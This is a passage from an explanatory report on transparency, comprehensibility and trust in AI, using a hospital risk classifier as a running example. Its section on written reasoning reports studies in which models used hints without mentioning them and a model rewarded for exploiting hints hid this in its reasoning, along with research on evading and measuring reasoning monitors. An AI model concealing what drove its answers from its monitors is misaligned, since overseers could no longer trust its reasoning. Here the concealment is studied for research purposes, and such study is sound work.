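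Article 13 does not apply yet. The dates below come mainly from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

| Duty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Makers of general-purpose models document them and publish a summary of the training content | Applies since 2 August 2025; the Commission can enforce it since 2 August 2026 |
| People must learn that they are dealing with AI, and deepfakes must carry labels (Article 50) | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
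| AI-generated content must carry machine-readable marks (Article 50(2)) | Applies since 2 August 2026, and since 2 December 2026 for certain systems already on the market before August |
| Article 13, for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include some in education, biometrics and migration | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13, for high-risk AI in regulated products | Applies from 2 August 2028 |

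The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law, postponed the high-risk dates. According to its preamble, this was because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare. According to the Parliament's timeline, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Companies therefore have little official guidance on how much transparency is enough.

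The duties already in force require less than Article 13 will. The European Commission (2026), in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, reported that more than 180 organisations had signed its code of practice on marking AI-generated content. OpenAI now publishes summaries of its training data to comply with the Act, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). A label that reads "you are talking to an AI" protects people from deception, but it doesn't help them judge whether the answers are good.

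Busuioc et al. (2023), in *Reclaiming transparency*, object that such rules let the company under scrutiny decide what outsiders see, with no outsider checking whether its account is accurate. They analysed the Act while it was still a proposal and argued that it replaced transparency with explanations from the provider. The final Act gives authorities enforcement powers, which answers part of the complaint. But a hospital that reads a vendor's instructions still has to take most of them on trust, even though the disclosure was meant to justify that trust.

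### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build products on. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering the resources that went into a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. A company earns the point for energy use by disclosing the figure, however large, so a high score is evidence of openness but not of good conduct.

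In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025), Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies, which averaged 41 out of 100.

| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The three highest-scoring companies sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one.

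The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues read the 2025 figure as a reversal of earlier progress. The drop probably overstates the change, because in 2025 they rewrote the indicators, made several of them stricter and added companies that scored badly. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. In 2024, 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

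No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much of a model's published test accuracy comes from memorization.

### Open to inspection and hard to understand

Some companies go further than documentation and publish the model's parameters, often called weights, for anyone to download. This makes the mechanism as open as it can be, but the model can still be very hard to understand. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the 671 billion weights of its R1 model in January 2025. Reading them at one per second without sleeping would take a person about 21,000 years, and that person would still know almost nothing about why the model gives the answers it does.

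Published weights still let researchers run the model on their own machines, test it on cases of their choosing and look for patterns inside it, without needing the developer's permission. A few specialists may come to understand parts of the model this way, but the doctors and patients who depend on its answers benefit only indirectly.

Open weights don't guarantee disclosure either. DeepSeek scored 32 on the transparency index and Alibaba, which also publishes weights, scored 26. The five companies with open weights did score higher on average than the eight without, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for much of that lead. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires. The report also describes a Swiss public consortium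 that published its model's weights, data and training code, which shows that full release is possible.

A simple model can also lack transparency, since a vendor can keep even a points score secret. Similarly, a system can be comprehensible in Doran's sense while its workings stay hidden.

Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that writers sometimes treat transparency as a property of an AI system and sometimes as a description of what people are in a position to know. This ambiguity causes part of the confusion. Publishing a model's weights makes it transparent to everyone in the first sense, but only to the few people who can interpret them in the second. Lipton's simulatability is transparency in the second sense because it depends on what a person can work through, which makes it almost a form of comprehensibility.

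*Seeing without knowing*, an article by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, criticises the assumption that people who can see a system can also know how it works and govern it. The criticism applies as much to disclosing information about a model as to releasing its weights. A hundred-page technical report may contain everything a hospital needs to know, and its doctors may still learn nothing from it.

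### Whether written reasoning shows what drove an answer

Anyone can read the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer, and most people can follow it, so it appears to be both transparent and comprehensible. It shows the mechanism behind the answer only if it is faithful, meaning that the written steps are the ones that produced the answer.

Lipton warned in 2016 that if developers reward explanations for satisfying people, they may end up with misleading ones, whether or not they intend to. He described a system in which one model chose the moves in a game and a second model explained the strategy. Its designers had trained the second model to imitate human players' explanations, so its explanations could sound right whatever the real reasons for a move were. He compared this to college admissions, where journalists and social scientists had found that praise for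 an applicant's "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They asked each model the same multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was very probably the reason, and a faithful account of its reasoning would mention it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%. In the remaining cases, a reader would have thought that the model had worked from the question alone.

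In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model by rewarding it for following hints to wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the hints more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six versions of the experiment, it mentioned them in its written reasoning less than 2% of the time. The models tested date from early 2025, and the percentages may not hold for later ones. Still, the experiments show that a model can write pages of fluent reasoning and leave out what decided its answer.

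However, a model may not need any written steps to use a hint that gives away the answer. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), by Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, distinguishes reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning that the model needs in order to compute it. When the researchers made the hidden task hard enough to require several steps, the models had to write those steps down, where a reader could find them. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers reported in *Monitoring Monitorability* that models which reasoned at greater length were generally easier to monitor from their text.

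These findings are compatible. Written reasoning is likely to be most faithful on hard problems, where the model depends on it, and least faithful about simple influences that take no work to apply. Unfortunately, the influences the hospital would most want to know about, such as a patient's race or a previous doctor's guess in the notes, are simple ones. If the text mentions one of them, that is good evidence of a problem, but the absence of a mention is only weak evidence that there is none. The hospital could check by applying Chen's method to its own records, changing only the previous doctor's guess to see whether the prediction changes and whether the written reasoning mentions the guess.

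## What trust means and how the three terms relate

After the hospital has read the vendor's documents and checked the classifier as well as it can, its doctors must still decide whether to act on a patient's "high risk" label. If they follow a wrong answer, the patient may be harmed and the doctors may be blamed. Most definitions of trust start from this kind of vulnerability. Machine learning researchers borrowed these definitions from two older fields, which study how people in organisations trust one another and how pilots, sailors and factory operators trust automatic controls.

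### Two borrowed definitions

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the party will do something important to the person who trusts. This willingness must not depend on the ability to monitor or control the other party. A manager who gives an employee an important account without checking every message to the client trusts the employee in this sense.

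How far the manager trusts the employee depends partly on how readily the manager trusts people in general, and partly on three beliefs about the employee:

- Ability is having the skills that the task requires.
- Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it.
- Integrity is keeping to principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable.

A person can have one of these qualities without the others. For example, a well-meaning mentor who doesn't understand office politics can ruin a young colleague's career. Ability also varies by task, so Mayer and colleagues argue that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?"

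They also separate trust from predictability, since we can predict what someone will do without being willing to take a risk on them. If a boss punishes everyone who brings bad news, employees can predict the punishment, so they keep bad news to themselves.

The definition covers only parties whom people perceive as acting by choice. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but doesn't trust it in this sense, because rain makes no choices. A classifier doesn't choose its output either, so on a strict reading the definition excludes it.

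Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, wrote for engineers and dropped the restriction, so the trusted agent can be a machine. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They also translate the three beliefs about people into beliefs about automation, which they call performance, process and purpose. The last column applies these to the hospital.

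| Basis of trust | What it concerns | Counterpart in people | A reason to trust the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | What the automation does | Ability | It was right about 94% of test patients |
| Process | How it works | Integrity | It weighs blood pressure and kidney function in a medically sensible way |
| Purpose | Why its designers built it | Benevolence | The vendor designed it to find patients in danger, and the hospital uses it for that |

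Test accuracy is evidence about performance, transparency of the mechanism is evidence about process, and disclosure can provide evidence about purpose. Lee and See cite research suggesting that trust is stable when it has several bases and fragile when it has only one. On that view, doctors who know only the classifier's 94% accuracy may abandon it after two or three bad errors in a week, even though a model with that accuracy will sometimes have such a week.

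### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In everyday speech, trusting a model, relying on it and calling it trustworthy mean roughly the same thing. Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is the behaviour of following the model's output. They use a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. A doctor may trust a classifier but have no time to use it. Another may distrust it but follow it because hospital rules require it. How often doctors follow the classifier is therefore an imperfect measure of their trust.

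Mayer and colleagues similarly distinguish trust from the risks people take because of it, although they treat trust as a willingness, which is closer to an intention. In their model, a person weighs trust against the perceived risk and acts if trust is greater. A doctor who trusts the classifier equally in both cases might order an extra blood test on its advice but refuse to send someone home from intensive care.

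Trustworthiness is a model's actual capacity to do what people trust it to do, whether or not anyone trusts it. Lee and See give examples in which trust did not match trustworthiness. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted an automated navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Engineers call the first error misuse and the second disuse.

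Calibrated trust avoids both because it matches how trustworthy the model is. Lee and See add two measures of how well trust follows a system's capabilities. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. If doctors would trust a classifier that is right 70% of the time almost as much as one that is right 94% of the time, their trust has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust follows differences between functions, situations or moments. Doctors whose trust has high specificity might follow the classifier on the general wards but double-check it on the new geriatric ward, where nobody has tested it.

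Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, examined 65 papers and found "calibrated trust" in 16 of them, "appropriate reliance" in 8 and "warranted trust" in 6, often with conflicting definitions. One paper calculated appropriate trust as the share of tasks on which people followed the model when it was right and ignored it when it was wrong. This measures reliance and in practice equals the accuracy of people's final decisions. Another defined justified trust as the ability to predict the model's output, which is close to Muggleton and colleagues' measure of comprehensibility. Two papers can therefore both report that explanations improved trust even though one measured decisions and the other understanding.

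### Trusting a prediction, trusting a model and handing over control

In machine learning, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, distinguish trusting a prediction from trusting a model. A person trusts a prediction if they are confident enough in it to act on it, and trusts a model if they expect it to behave reasonably once it is in use. Hospital managers deciding whether to buy the classifier need to judge the model. A doctor at the bedside needs to judge one prediction, and the 94% is only an average over many patients. If the doctor knows something that makes this patient unusual, such as a recent operation missing from the record, they may reasonably reject the prediction and still trust the model.

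Lipton describes several things people might mean by trust besides confidence that a model will perform well. One is feeling at ease. A person may be more comfortable with a model they understand, even if the understanding serves no purpose. Survey respondents who say they trust a model may therefore be reporting only that it feels familiar.

Another meaning of trust is confidence that a model will perform well on people's real objectives when these differ from its training objective. Lipton's example is a model that forecasts crime so that police can decide where to send officers. People might trust its forecasts to be accurate but not trust it to account for racial bias in the data, or for the extra arrests that result from sending officers where it forecasts crime.

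Lipton also suggests that trusting a model might mean being comfortable handing control to it. That comfort depends on which cases the model gets right as well as how many. Suppose the hospital's doctors, working alone, would misjudge 80 of the 1,000 test patients, and two classifiers would each misjudge 60.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94% | 94% |
| Where its 60 errors fall | All on patients the doctors would also misjudge | All on patients the doctors would judge correctly |
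| Patients who gain if it replaces the doctors | 20 | 80 |
| Patients who lose | 0 | 60 |
| Patients whom either the doctors or the classifier judge correctly | 940 | 1,000 |

Either classifier would make 20 fewer errors than the doctors. The doctors could not have corrected any of A's mistakes, so the hospital loses nothing by handing control to A. They could have corrected all 60 of B's mistakes if they had known when to overrule it. Test accuracy doesn't show this difference because it doesn't depend on what the doctors would have decided.

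### Risk and the explicit contract

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2021) tried to combine these senses into a single account. They begin with risk, arguing that a person can trust a model only if they see that it might, but will not certainly, do something they would regard as bad. A loan officer who uses a model to score applicants takes such a risk, because an applicant with a good score may still default. If the officer believed that the score could never be wrong, or did not care about defaults, their attitude would not count as trust.

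This rules out many experiments as measures of trust. Asking people whether they trust a model does not measure trust if they already know the answer and lose nothing when the model is wrong. Jacovi and colleagues looked at seven datasets that researchers commonly use to study explanations of language-processing models, and estimated that only two or three involve both enough effort for people to depend on a model and enough at stake for an error to matter. In one of these, the task is to decide whether a report of a clinical trial shows that a treatment worked. Their cut-offs are rough because they estimated effort from the length of the text.

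Jacovi and colleagues next require an explicit contract, which states what the person trusts the model to do. The contract might be to give correct answers, treat patients of different races equally, keep records private, or be transparent. They suggest taking contracts from the European Commission's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI, which list seven requirements, including robustness, privacy and accountability. Like the question "to do what?", a contract prevents people from treating good performance on one task as a reason to trust the model in general.

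With a person H, a model M and a contract C, their definitions are:

- M is trustworthy to C if M is capable of maintaining C.
- H trusts M to maintain C if H perceives M as trustworthy to C and accepts vulnerability to M's actions.
- H distrusts M if H perceives M as not trustworthy to C and therefore does not accept that vulnerability.

Distrust is a belief that the model will fail, which is different from having no opinion. A doctor who has never heard of the model neither trusts nor distrusts it.

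A contract must also state where it applies. *Contextual Trust* (Kearns, 2022) gives the example of lending a car to a friend who had recently got their licence in a quiet suburb. The friend then drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco. Kearns still lends the friend the car, but only for driving near home. The licence was good evidence about suburban driving, much as the hospital's 94% is good evidence about patients like those in the test set.

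### A model that is right half the time

Jacovi and colleagues use an imaginary case to argue that trusting a model to be correct is different from believing that it has high accuracy. In this case, a model chooses between two labels and is right 50% of the time. Its errors might follow a pattern, even though it is no more accurate than a coin toss.

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 patients as "high risk" or "low risk", and is correct for 90% of the 500 patients under 65 and 10% of the 500 older patients. A doctor who knows this can follow the classifier for younger patients and reverse its labels for older ones, because when one label is wrong, the other is right.

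| | Correct answers from the classifier | Correct answers from the doctor who reverses it for older patients |
|---|---|---|
| 500 patients under 65 | 450 | 450 |
| 500 patients aged 65 or over | 50 | 450 |
| All 1,000 patients | 500 (50%) | 900 (90%) |

The classifier is the same in both columns, and the 40-point difference comes entirely from the doctor's knowledge of the pattern. A more cautious doctor might instead ignore the classifier for older patients. If that doctor did no better than chance with them, the total would be about 700.

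Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's correctness depends on whether users have access to the patterns that separate its correct answers from its errors. The hospital case shows that accuracy can badly understate how useful a model is to an informed person, but the general conclusion seems too strong. If the hospital's 60 errors in 1,000 were scattered with no pattern, its doctors could still reasonably trust the classifier to be correct about 94% of the time.

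It is also unclear what to call the doctor's attitude. The doctor expects the classifier to be wrong about older patients and makes use of its errors. This is prediction without trust by Mayer and colleagues' standard, like predicting that a boss will punish bearers of bad news. By Jacovi and colleagues' definitions, the doctor trusts the classifier for one group and distrusts it for the other, and the whole gain comes from the distrust. They accept that distrust can be useful in this way and argue that it lets people get value from imperfect models.

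An explanation of the model could reveal the pattern, but so could a test report that gave accuracy by age group. The case is therefore a reason not to rely on average accuracy alone, and it does not establish whether people need to understand how a model works.

### Warranted trust and where it comes from

People can trust a model for reasons unrelated to its quality. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a user who trusts a model because its interface looks polished. Good interfaces and good models often go together, since a company with a large budget can pay for both. But if the model got worse and the interface stayed the same, the user's trust would not change. They call such trust unwarranted. Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the model's ability to keep the contract could change the user's trust.

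Trust in a good model can be unwarranted under this definition. The user with the polished screen may come to no harm if the model is excellent, but has no protection if the next version is poor.

Jacovi and colleagues recognise two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from the model's reasoning. The user must understand how the model really reaches its answers, and that reasoning must match what the user considers good reasoning for the task. A doctor might gain intrinsic trust from learning that the classifier gives great weight to kidney function and none to the patient's room number. An explanation with poor fidelity cannot warrant this trust, however convincing it sounds, because it describes reasoning the model did not do.

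The user also needs expectations to compare with the model's reasoning. A patient might follow every step of a small decision tree and gain no intrinsic trust, because the patient doesn't know which steps are medically sensible. Agreement with expectations is also a less reliable sign of a model's quality when the expectations themselves are poor. A doctor with outdated expectations, for example, could distrust a good model and trust a bad one.

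Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour. Jacovi and colleagues compare it to trusting a doctor because of a long record of correct diagnoses. People can base it on the judgment of experts who have examined the model, on results collected while the model is in use, or on test sets. In each case they are trusting the evaluation as well as the model. For a test score to warrant trust, the labels must be right, the test cases must represent the cases the model is used on, any distribution shift must be negligible, and the measure must match the contract.

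The hospital's 94% accuracy could meet every condition except the last. If doctors trust the classifier not to miss emergencies, accuracy is a poor measure, because sixty missed emergencies would produce the same score as sixty false alarms.

### Changing the model to see whether trust moves

Asking people how much they trust a model cannot show whether their trust is warranted. Jacovi and colleagues propose an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust, change the model's real quality, and measure trust again. They could weaken the model, improve it, or replace it with one that is always right. The more trust changes in response, the more of it was warranted.

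Suppose doctors rate their trust in the hospital's classifier at 8 out of 10 on average. In a simulation with past patients, researchers secretly replace it with a less accurate one that is right 70% of the time. If the average rating falls to 5, the classifier's quality was causing at least part of the trust. If it stays at 8, the trust may have come from the screen, the vendor's reputation or habit.

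But it may also stay at 8 because the doctors could not have noticed the change. Among 20 patients, the original classifier would make about one error and the weaker one about six, which is easy to see if the doctors learn the outcomes. But the hospital's label is a complication within thirty days, so in real use the full evidence would take a month to arrive. Doctors who trusted the classifier because of a sound test report would also have no reason to change their minds until someone repeated the test. A fair version of the experiment has to give people the evidence their trust depends on. It would also help to change only the screen for another group, whose trust should stay the same.

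The experiment checks whether trust responds to quality, but not whether the level of trust is right. Doctors might expect the original classifier to be right 99% of the time and the weaker one 90%, when both figures are too high. Their trust would still be at least partly warranted, because it responds to quality. Jacovi and colleagues use "calibrated" as another word for "warranted", but this example shows why the two are better kept apart. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that trust can also be at the right level without being warranted. In their example, people trust a shopping website to some degree because of its attractive design, and this may happen to be as much trust as the site deserves.

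### Whether machines can be trusted at all

Some philosophers think "trust" is the wrong word to use about machines. They accept that people can rely on a machine, which means acting on the supposition that it will do something, as drivers rely on seat belts, but they think trust requires more. Kearns traces the distinction to the philosopher Annette Baier, who argued in 1986 that broken trust can leave a person feeling betrayed, while failed reliance leaves them only disappointed. A driver whose seat belt snaps may be furious with the manufacturer, but it would make no sense to feel betrayed by the belt.

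Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, who reject the conclusion, set out the argument in three steps:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill, or keeps moral obligations towards the person who trusts it.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. Therefore AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

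The conclusion means that trustworthiness does not apply to AI systems, just as colour does not apply to numbers, so they are not untrustworthy in the way a liar is. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who served on the expert group behind the European guidelines, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense".

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, reaches the same conclusion by comparing three philosophical accounts of trust. On the rational account, trusting someone means predicting that they will do as expected and judging the risk worth taking. The affective account adds a belief in their goodwill, and the normative account adds a belief that they will do what they ought to. AI can satisfy only the rational account, which Ryan regards as a description of reliance. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, applies the objection to medicine and worries about how relationships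 of trust in clinics will change when patients have to rely on machines.

Ryan's main practical concern is responsibility. If a hospital tells patients they can trust its classifier, it may encourage them to blame the classifier if they are harmed, when the people who built it and chose to use it should be held responsible.

Mark Coeckelbergh defends applying the word "trust" to machines, arguing that a machine can be the object of "quasi trust" if it appears to people as something like a social partner. Ryan answers that this is misplaced trust. Jacovi and colleagues similarly observe that people attribute intentions to AI, so "reliance" does not describe their attitude. The fact that people do this is a good reason for psychologists to study trust in AI, but it doesn't show that their trust is appropriate.

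Other replies remove goodwill from the definition. According to Zanotti and colleagues, Andrea Ferrario and colleagues define trust in a medical AI as a doctor's willingness to rely on it without seeking further information about what it can do. A doctor who checks the classifier's answers against later outcomes only relies on it, and begins to trust it when they decide to stop checking. This definition gives trust a clear meaning that can apply to machines. It also shows why trust can be dangerous, since a doctor who has stopped checking will not notice when the patient population changes.

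Zanotti and colleagues object that definitions like this barely distinguish a trustworthy system from a merely reliable one. They propose treating trust in people and trust in AI as separate notions with a shared core, where the second would also cover the ethical choices people make in designing and using a system. For the hospital's classifier, someone had to choose how high the estimated risk must be before a patient is labelled "high risk", and so how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed emergency. The classifier could apply that threshold with perfect reliability and still reflect a choice that patients would reject if they knew about it.

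The objection is persuasive about blame, since a classifier cannot be morally responsible for its errors. It has less force against research on whether people are more willing to take risks on better models, because researchers could replace "trust" with "willingness to rely" in every experiment and get the same results.

### How transparency, comprehensibility and trust fit together

The three terms describe different kinds of thing. Transparency is a property of a model, or of what its makers disclose about it. Comprehensibility depends on both the model and the reader, so a decision tree may be comprehensible to a doctor but not to a patient. Trust is a person's attitude towards a model.

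Transparency does not guarantee comprehensibility, although people who campaign for openness often hope that opening a model will let people understand it and that understanding it will lead them to trust it. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if thousands of inputs contribute to a linear model's prediction, users cannot reasonably be expected to understand why the model made it, even though they can inspect every weight.

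Comprehensibility does not guarantee trust either. One of the neurologists who rated short, readable rules for detecting mental impairment was almost entirely unwilling to follow the rules learned without medical constraints. Understanding a model can also lower trust for good reason. Ribeiro and colleagues found that a text classifier with 94% test accuracy was relying on irrelevant words such as "Posting". A company that judges its explanations by how much they increase trust will count a case like this as a failure, even though the explanation gave users what they needed.

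Trust does not require transparency or comprehensibility either. A patient who cannot read the classifier's code, and would not understand it, may still trust the classifier because an independent expert has tested it for years. Lee and See argue that trust guides people's reliance on automation when the automation is too complex to understand completely. Understanding can therefore replace trust as well as support it. Kearns quotes a rule used by computer security engineers, "never trust, always verify". A doctor who verified each of the classifier's answers before acting would not need to trust it, but would have to do much of the work it was supposed to save.

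Finally, trust does not guarantee trustworthiness. Jacovi and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues in which an interface increased doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving their accuracy. A hospital that asked its doctors only how much they trusted such a tool would record an improvement without any benefit to patients.

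## Why test accuracy is too simple a proxy for trust

If trusting a classifier only means expecting it to be right, its past accuracy seems to be all the evidence a hospital needs. Lipton raised this view to question it, but there are good arguments for it. A test score measures something doctors care about, and a vendor can't improve it by writing a more persuasive explanation. People already trust many systems on their record alone. Doshi-Velez and Kim, who argue for more rigorous research on interpretability, think systems don't need explanations when errors have no serious consequences, or when people have studied the system well and proved it in real use. Their examples include postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance.

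A new classifier has no record of real use, so people have to judge it by its test score instead. Critics consider the score a poor substitute because the test cases may not resemble those in real use, accuracy gives all errors equal weight, and the labels may leave out some of what people want from the model.

### A text classifier that learned the wrong words

The classifier that relied on the word "Posting" had to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. Ribeiro and colleagues trained it on messages from internet discussion groups. "Posting" belongs to the message header and has nothing to do with religion, but it appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The test messages came from the same collection, so the word was just as useful there.

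To test the classifier beyond these messages, the researchers collected 819 web pages on each subject. They also trained a second version on the messages after removing many of the features that would not generalize.

| | Original classifier | Cleaned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test messages | 94.0% | 88.6% |
| Accuracy on new web pages | 57.3% | 69.0% |

Anyone choosing by test accuracy would pick the original classifier, which does little better than chance on web pages. Headers and names probably don't account for all of its 37-point loss in accuracy, because the cleaned classifier also lost about 20 points. Web pages differ from discussion messages in style and vocabulary, so even a classifier that used only sensible words might do worse on them.

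Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME, a local approximation method they introduced in the same paper, to expose the problem. LIME deletes random words from thousands of copies of a message, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a linear model that uses only a few words. Copies most like the original count more in the fit.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

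Here z is an altered copy, f(z) is the classifier's probability of "atheism" for it, z′ lists which of the original words it still contains, and π(z) is its weight. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, in this case by ruling out any g that uses more than the permitted number of words. The first term measures only how badly g matches the classifier near this message, so the explanation may not hold for other messages. A second algorithm therefore picks a few messages whose explanations together cover as many of the important words as possible.

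The researchers then showed explanations of both classifiers to crowdsourcing workers who knew a little about religion and were not machine learning experts. Each worker saw up to six messages, each with up to six highlighted words, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. The workers were good at picking the cleaned one. In another experiment, workers marked words that seemed irrelevant, and the researchers retrained the original classifier without them. Three rounds, each by a different worker, took just under 11 minutes in total on average and improved accuracy on the web pages, which the workers had never seen.

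Looking at errors without explanations may not have been enough to reveal the problem. Ribeiro and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people examined many mistakes on the same messages and never noticed it. But the explanation is easy to judge in this case, because anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism. A doctor would find it much harder to tell whether an unusual combination of blood results was a sign of illness or an accident of the data.

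The best-known experiment in the paper used photographs of wolves and huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier misclassified a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible basis for its predictions. After they saw explanations that highlighted the snow, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the background.

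The experiment shows that explanations can reveal a planted fault that is obvious once pointed out. It did not include a well-made classifier for comparison, so it can't show whether explanations would also have made students distrust a good model. The students also answered the same questions twice, and the repetition may have made some of them more suspicious.

### Leakage

Data leakage occurs when the training and test data contain information about the answer that won't be available when the model is used. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which patients' identification numbers correlated strongly with the diagnosis. A model could use the numbers to score well on held-out patients without learning anything about the disease.

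Leakage is common in published research. In a 2023 survey of 17 scientific fields, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found 294 papers affected by it, and by mid-2024 their list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. Roth (2026), who reports these figures in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured how much different mistakes inflate a score by running a correct procedure and a faulty one on each of up to 2,047 datasets and comparing the resulting AUC.

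| Mistake | Average inflation of AUC |
|---|---|
| Using test cases to rescale the data before training | Close to zero |
| Choosing between versions of a model by their test scores | 0.040 |
| Training from ten random starting points and reporting the best | 0.045 |
| Splitting records at random when the patterns in them change over time | 0.023 |

Textbooks give most attention to the first mistake, which turned out to matter least. The last figure comes from only 14 datasets and is less certain than the others. An inflation of 0.04 could lift a model over a hospital's minimum standard when its real performance falls short. The problem from random starting points disappears in datasets of about 5,000 cases or more, but many medical studies are smaller than that. *scicode-lint* (2026) cites a finding that 45% of the MRI studies in one brain-imaging meta-analysis used procedures consistent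 with leakage.

Models can score much lower on a new test set even when it is collected in the same way as the original. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, by following the original collection method. Every model they tried lost between 11 and 14 percentage points, far more than chance would explain. Roth attributes the drop to years of reusing the original test set, while Recht and colleagues thought the new photographs were slightly harder.

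A less obvious kind of leakage affects data that come in groups. A laboratory might photograph thousands of bacteria grown from only ten samples. If it divides the photographs at random, every sample will appear in both the training and the test set, and a model can score well by recognising the samples. Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis (2026), in *Beyond Perfect Scores*, published a test for this in January 2026. They reassign the labels among the samples at random, so that all the bacteria from one sample still share a label but the label is arbitrary. They then train and test the model again, and repeat this for many or all of the possible assignments. The result is

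p = (assignments on which the model is at least as accurate as on the real labels) / (all assignments tried)

If p is high, the model does as well with meaningless labels as with real ones, so its accuracy is no evidence that it has learned how the inputs relate to the real labels.

The researchers tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 in one group and 5 to 9 in the other. There are 252 ways to divide ten digits into two groups of five. A small neural network reached about 99% accuracy, but p was above 0.9, because it could learn almost any other division equally well. It had memorised which digits were in each group, and no common property of 0 to 4 would help it classify an eleventh digit. They then rotated one group by about 45 degrees, which created a real difference between the groups. The network's accuracy rose only to 99.9%, but p fell to 0.008.

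On real data, a model identified antimicrobial resistance in bacteria from ten samples with 72% accuracy, but nearly a third of arbitrary labellings of the samples gave results at least as good (p = 0.31). A laboratory would therefore have little reason to trust the 72% when using the model on new patients.

The method can also raise false alarms. A second type of network had a p of 0.34 on the digits rotated by 45 degrees, even though there was a real difference. One of the bacterial tasks had only five samples, which allow ten assignments, so p could never fall below 0.1 however good the model was. A high p is a reason to doubt an accuracy figure, but it doesn't prove that the model has learned nothing useful.

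### A sepsis model in other hospitals

Outside validation, in which independent researchers test a finished model on data its developers did not use, is the most direct way to find out whether a score carries over. A well-known example is the sepsis model whose alerts the University of Michigan paused in 2020. Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters. With that many encounters, the margin of error from chance alone is tiny.

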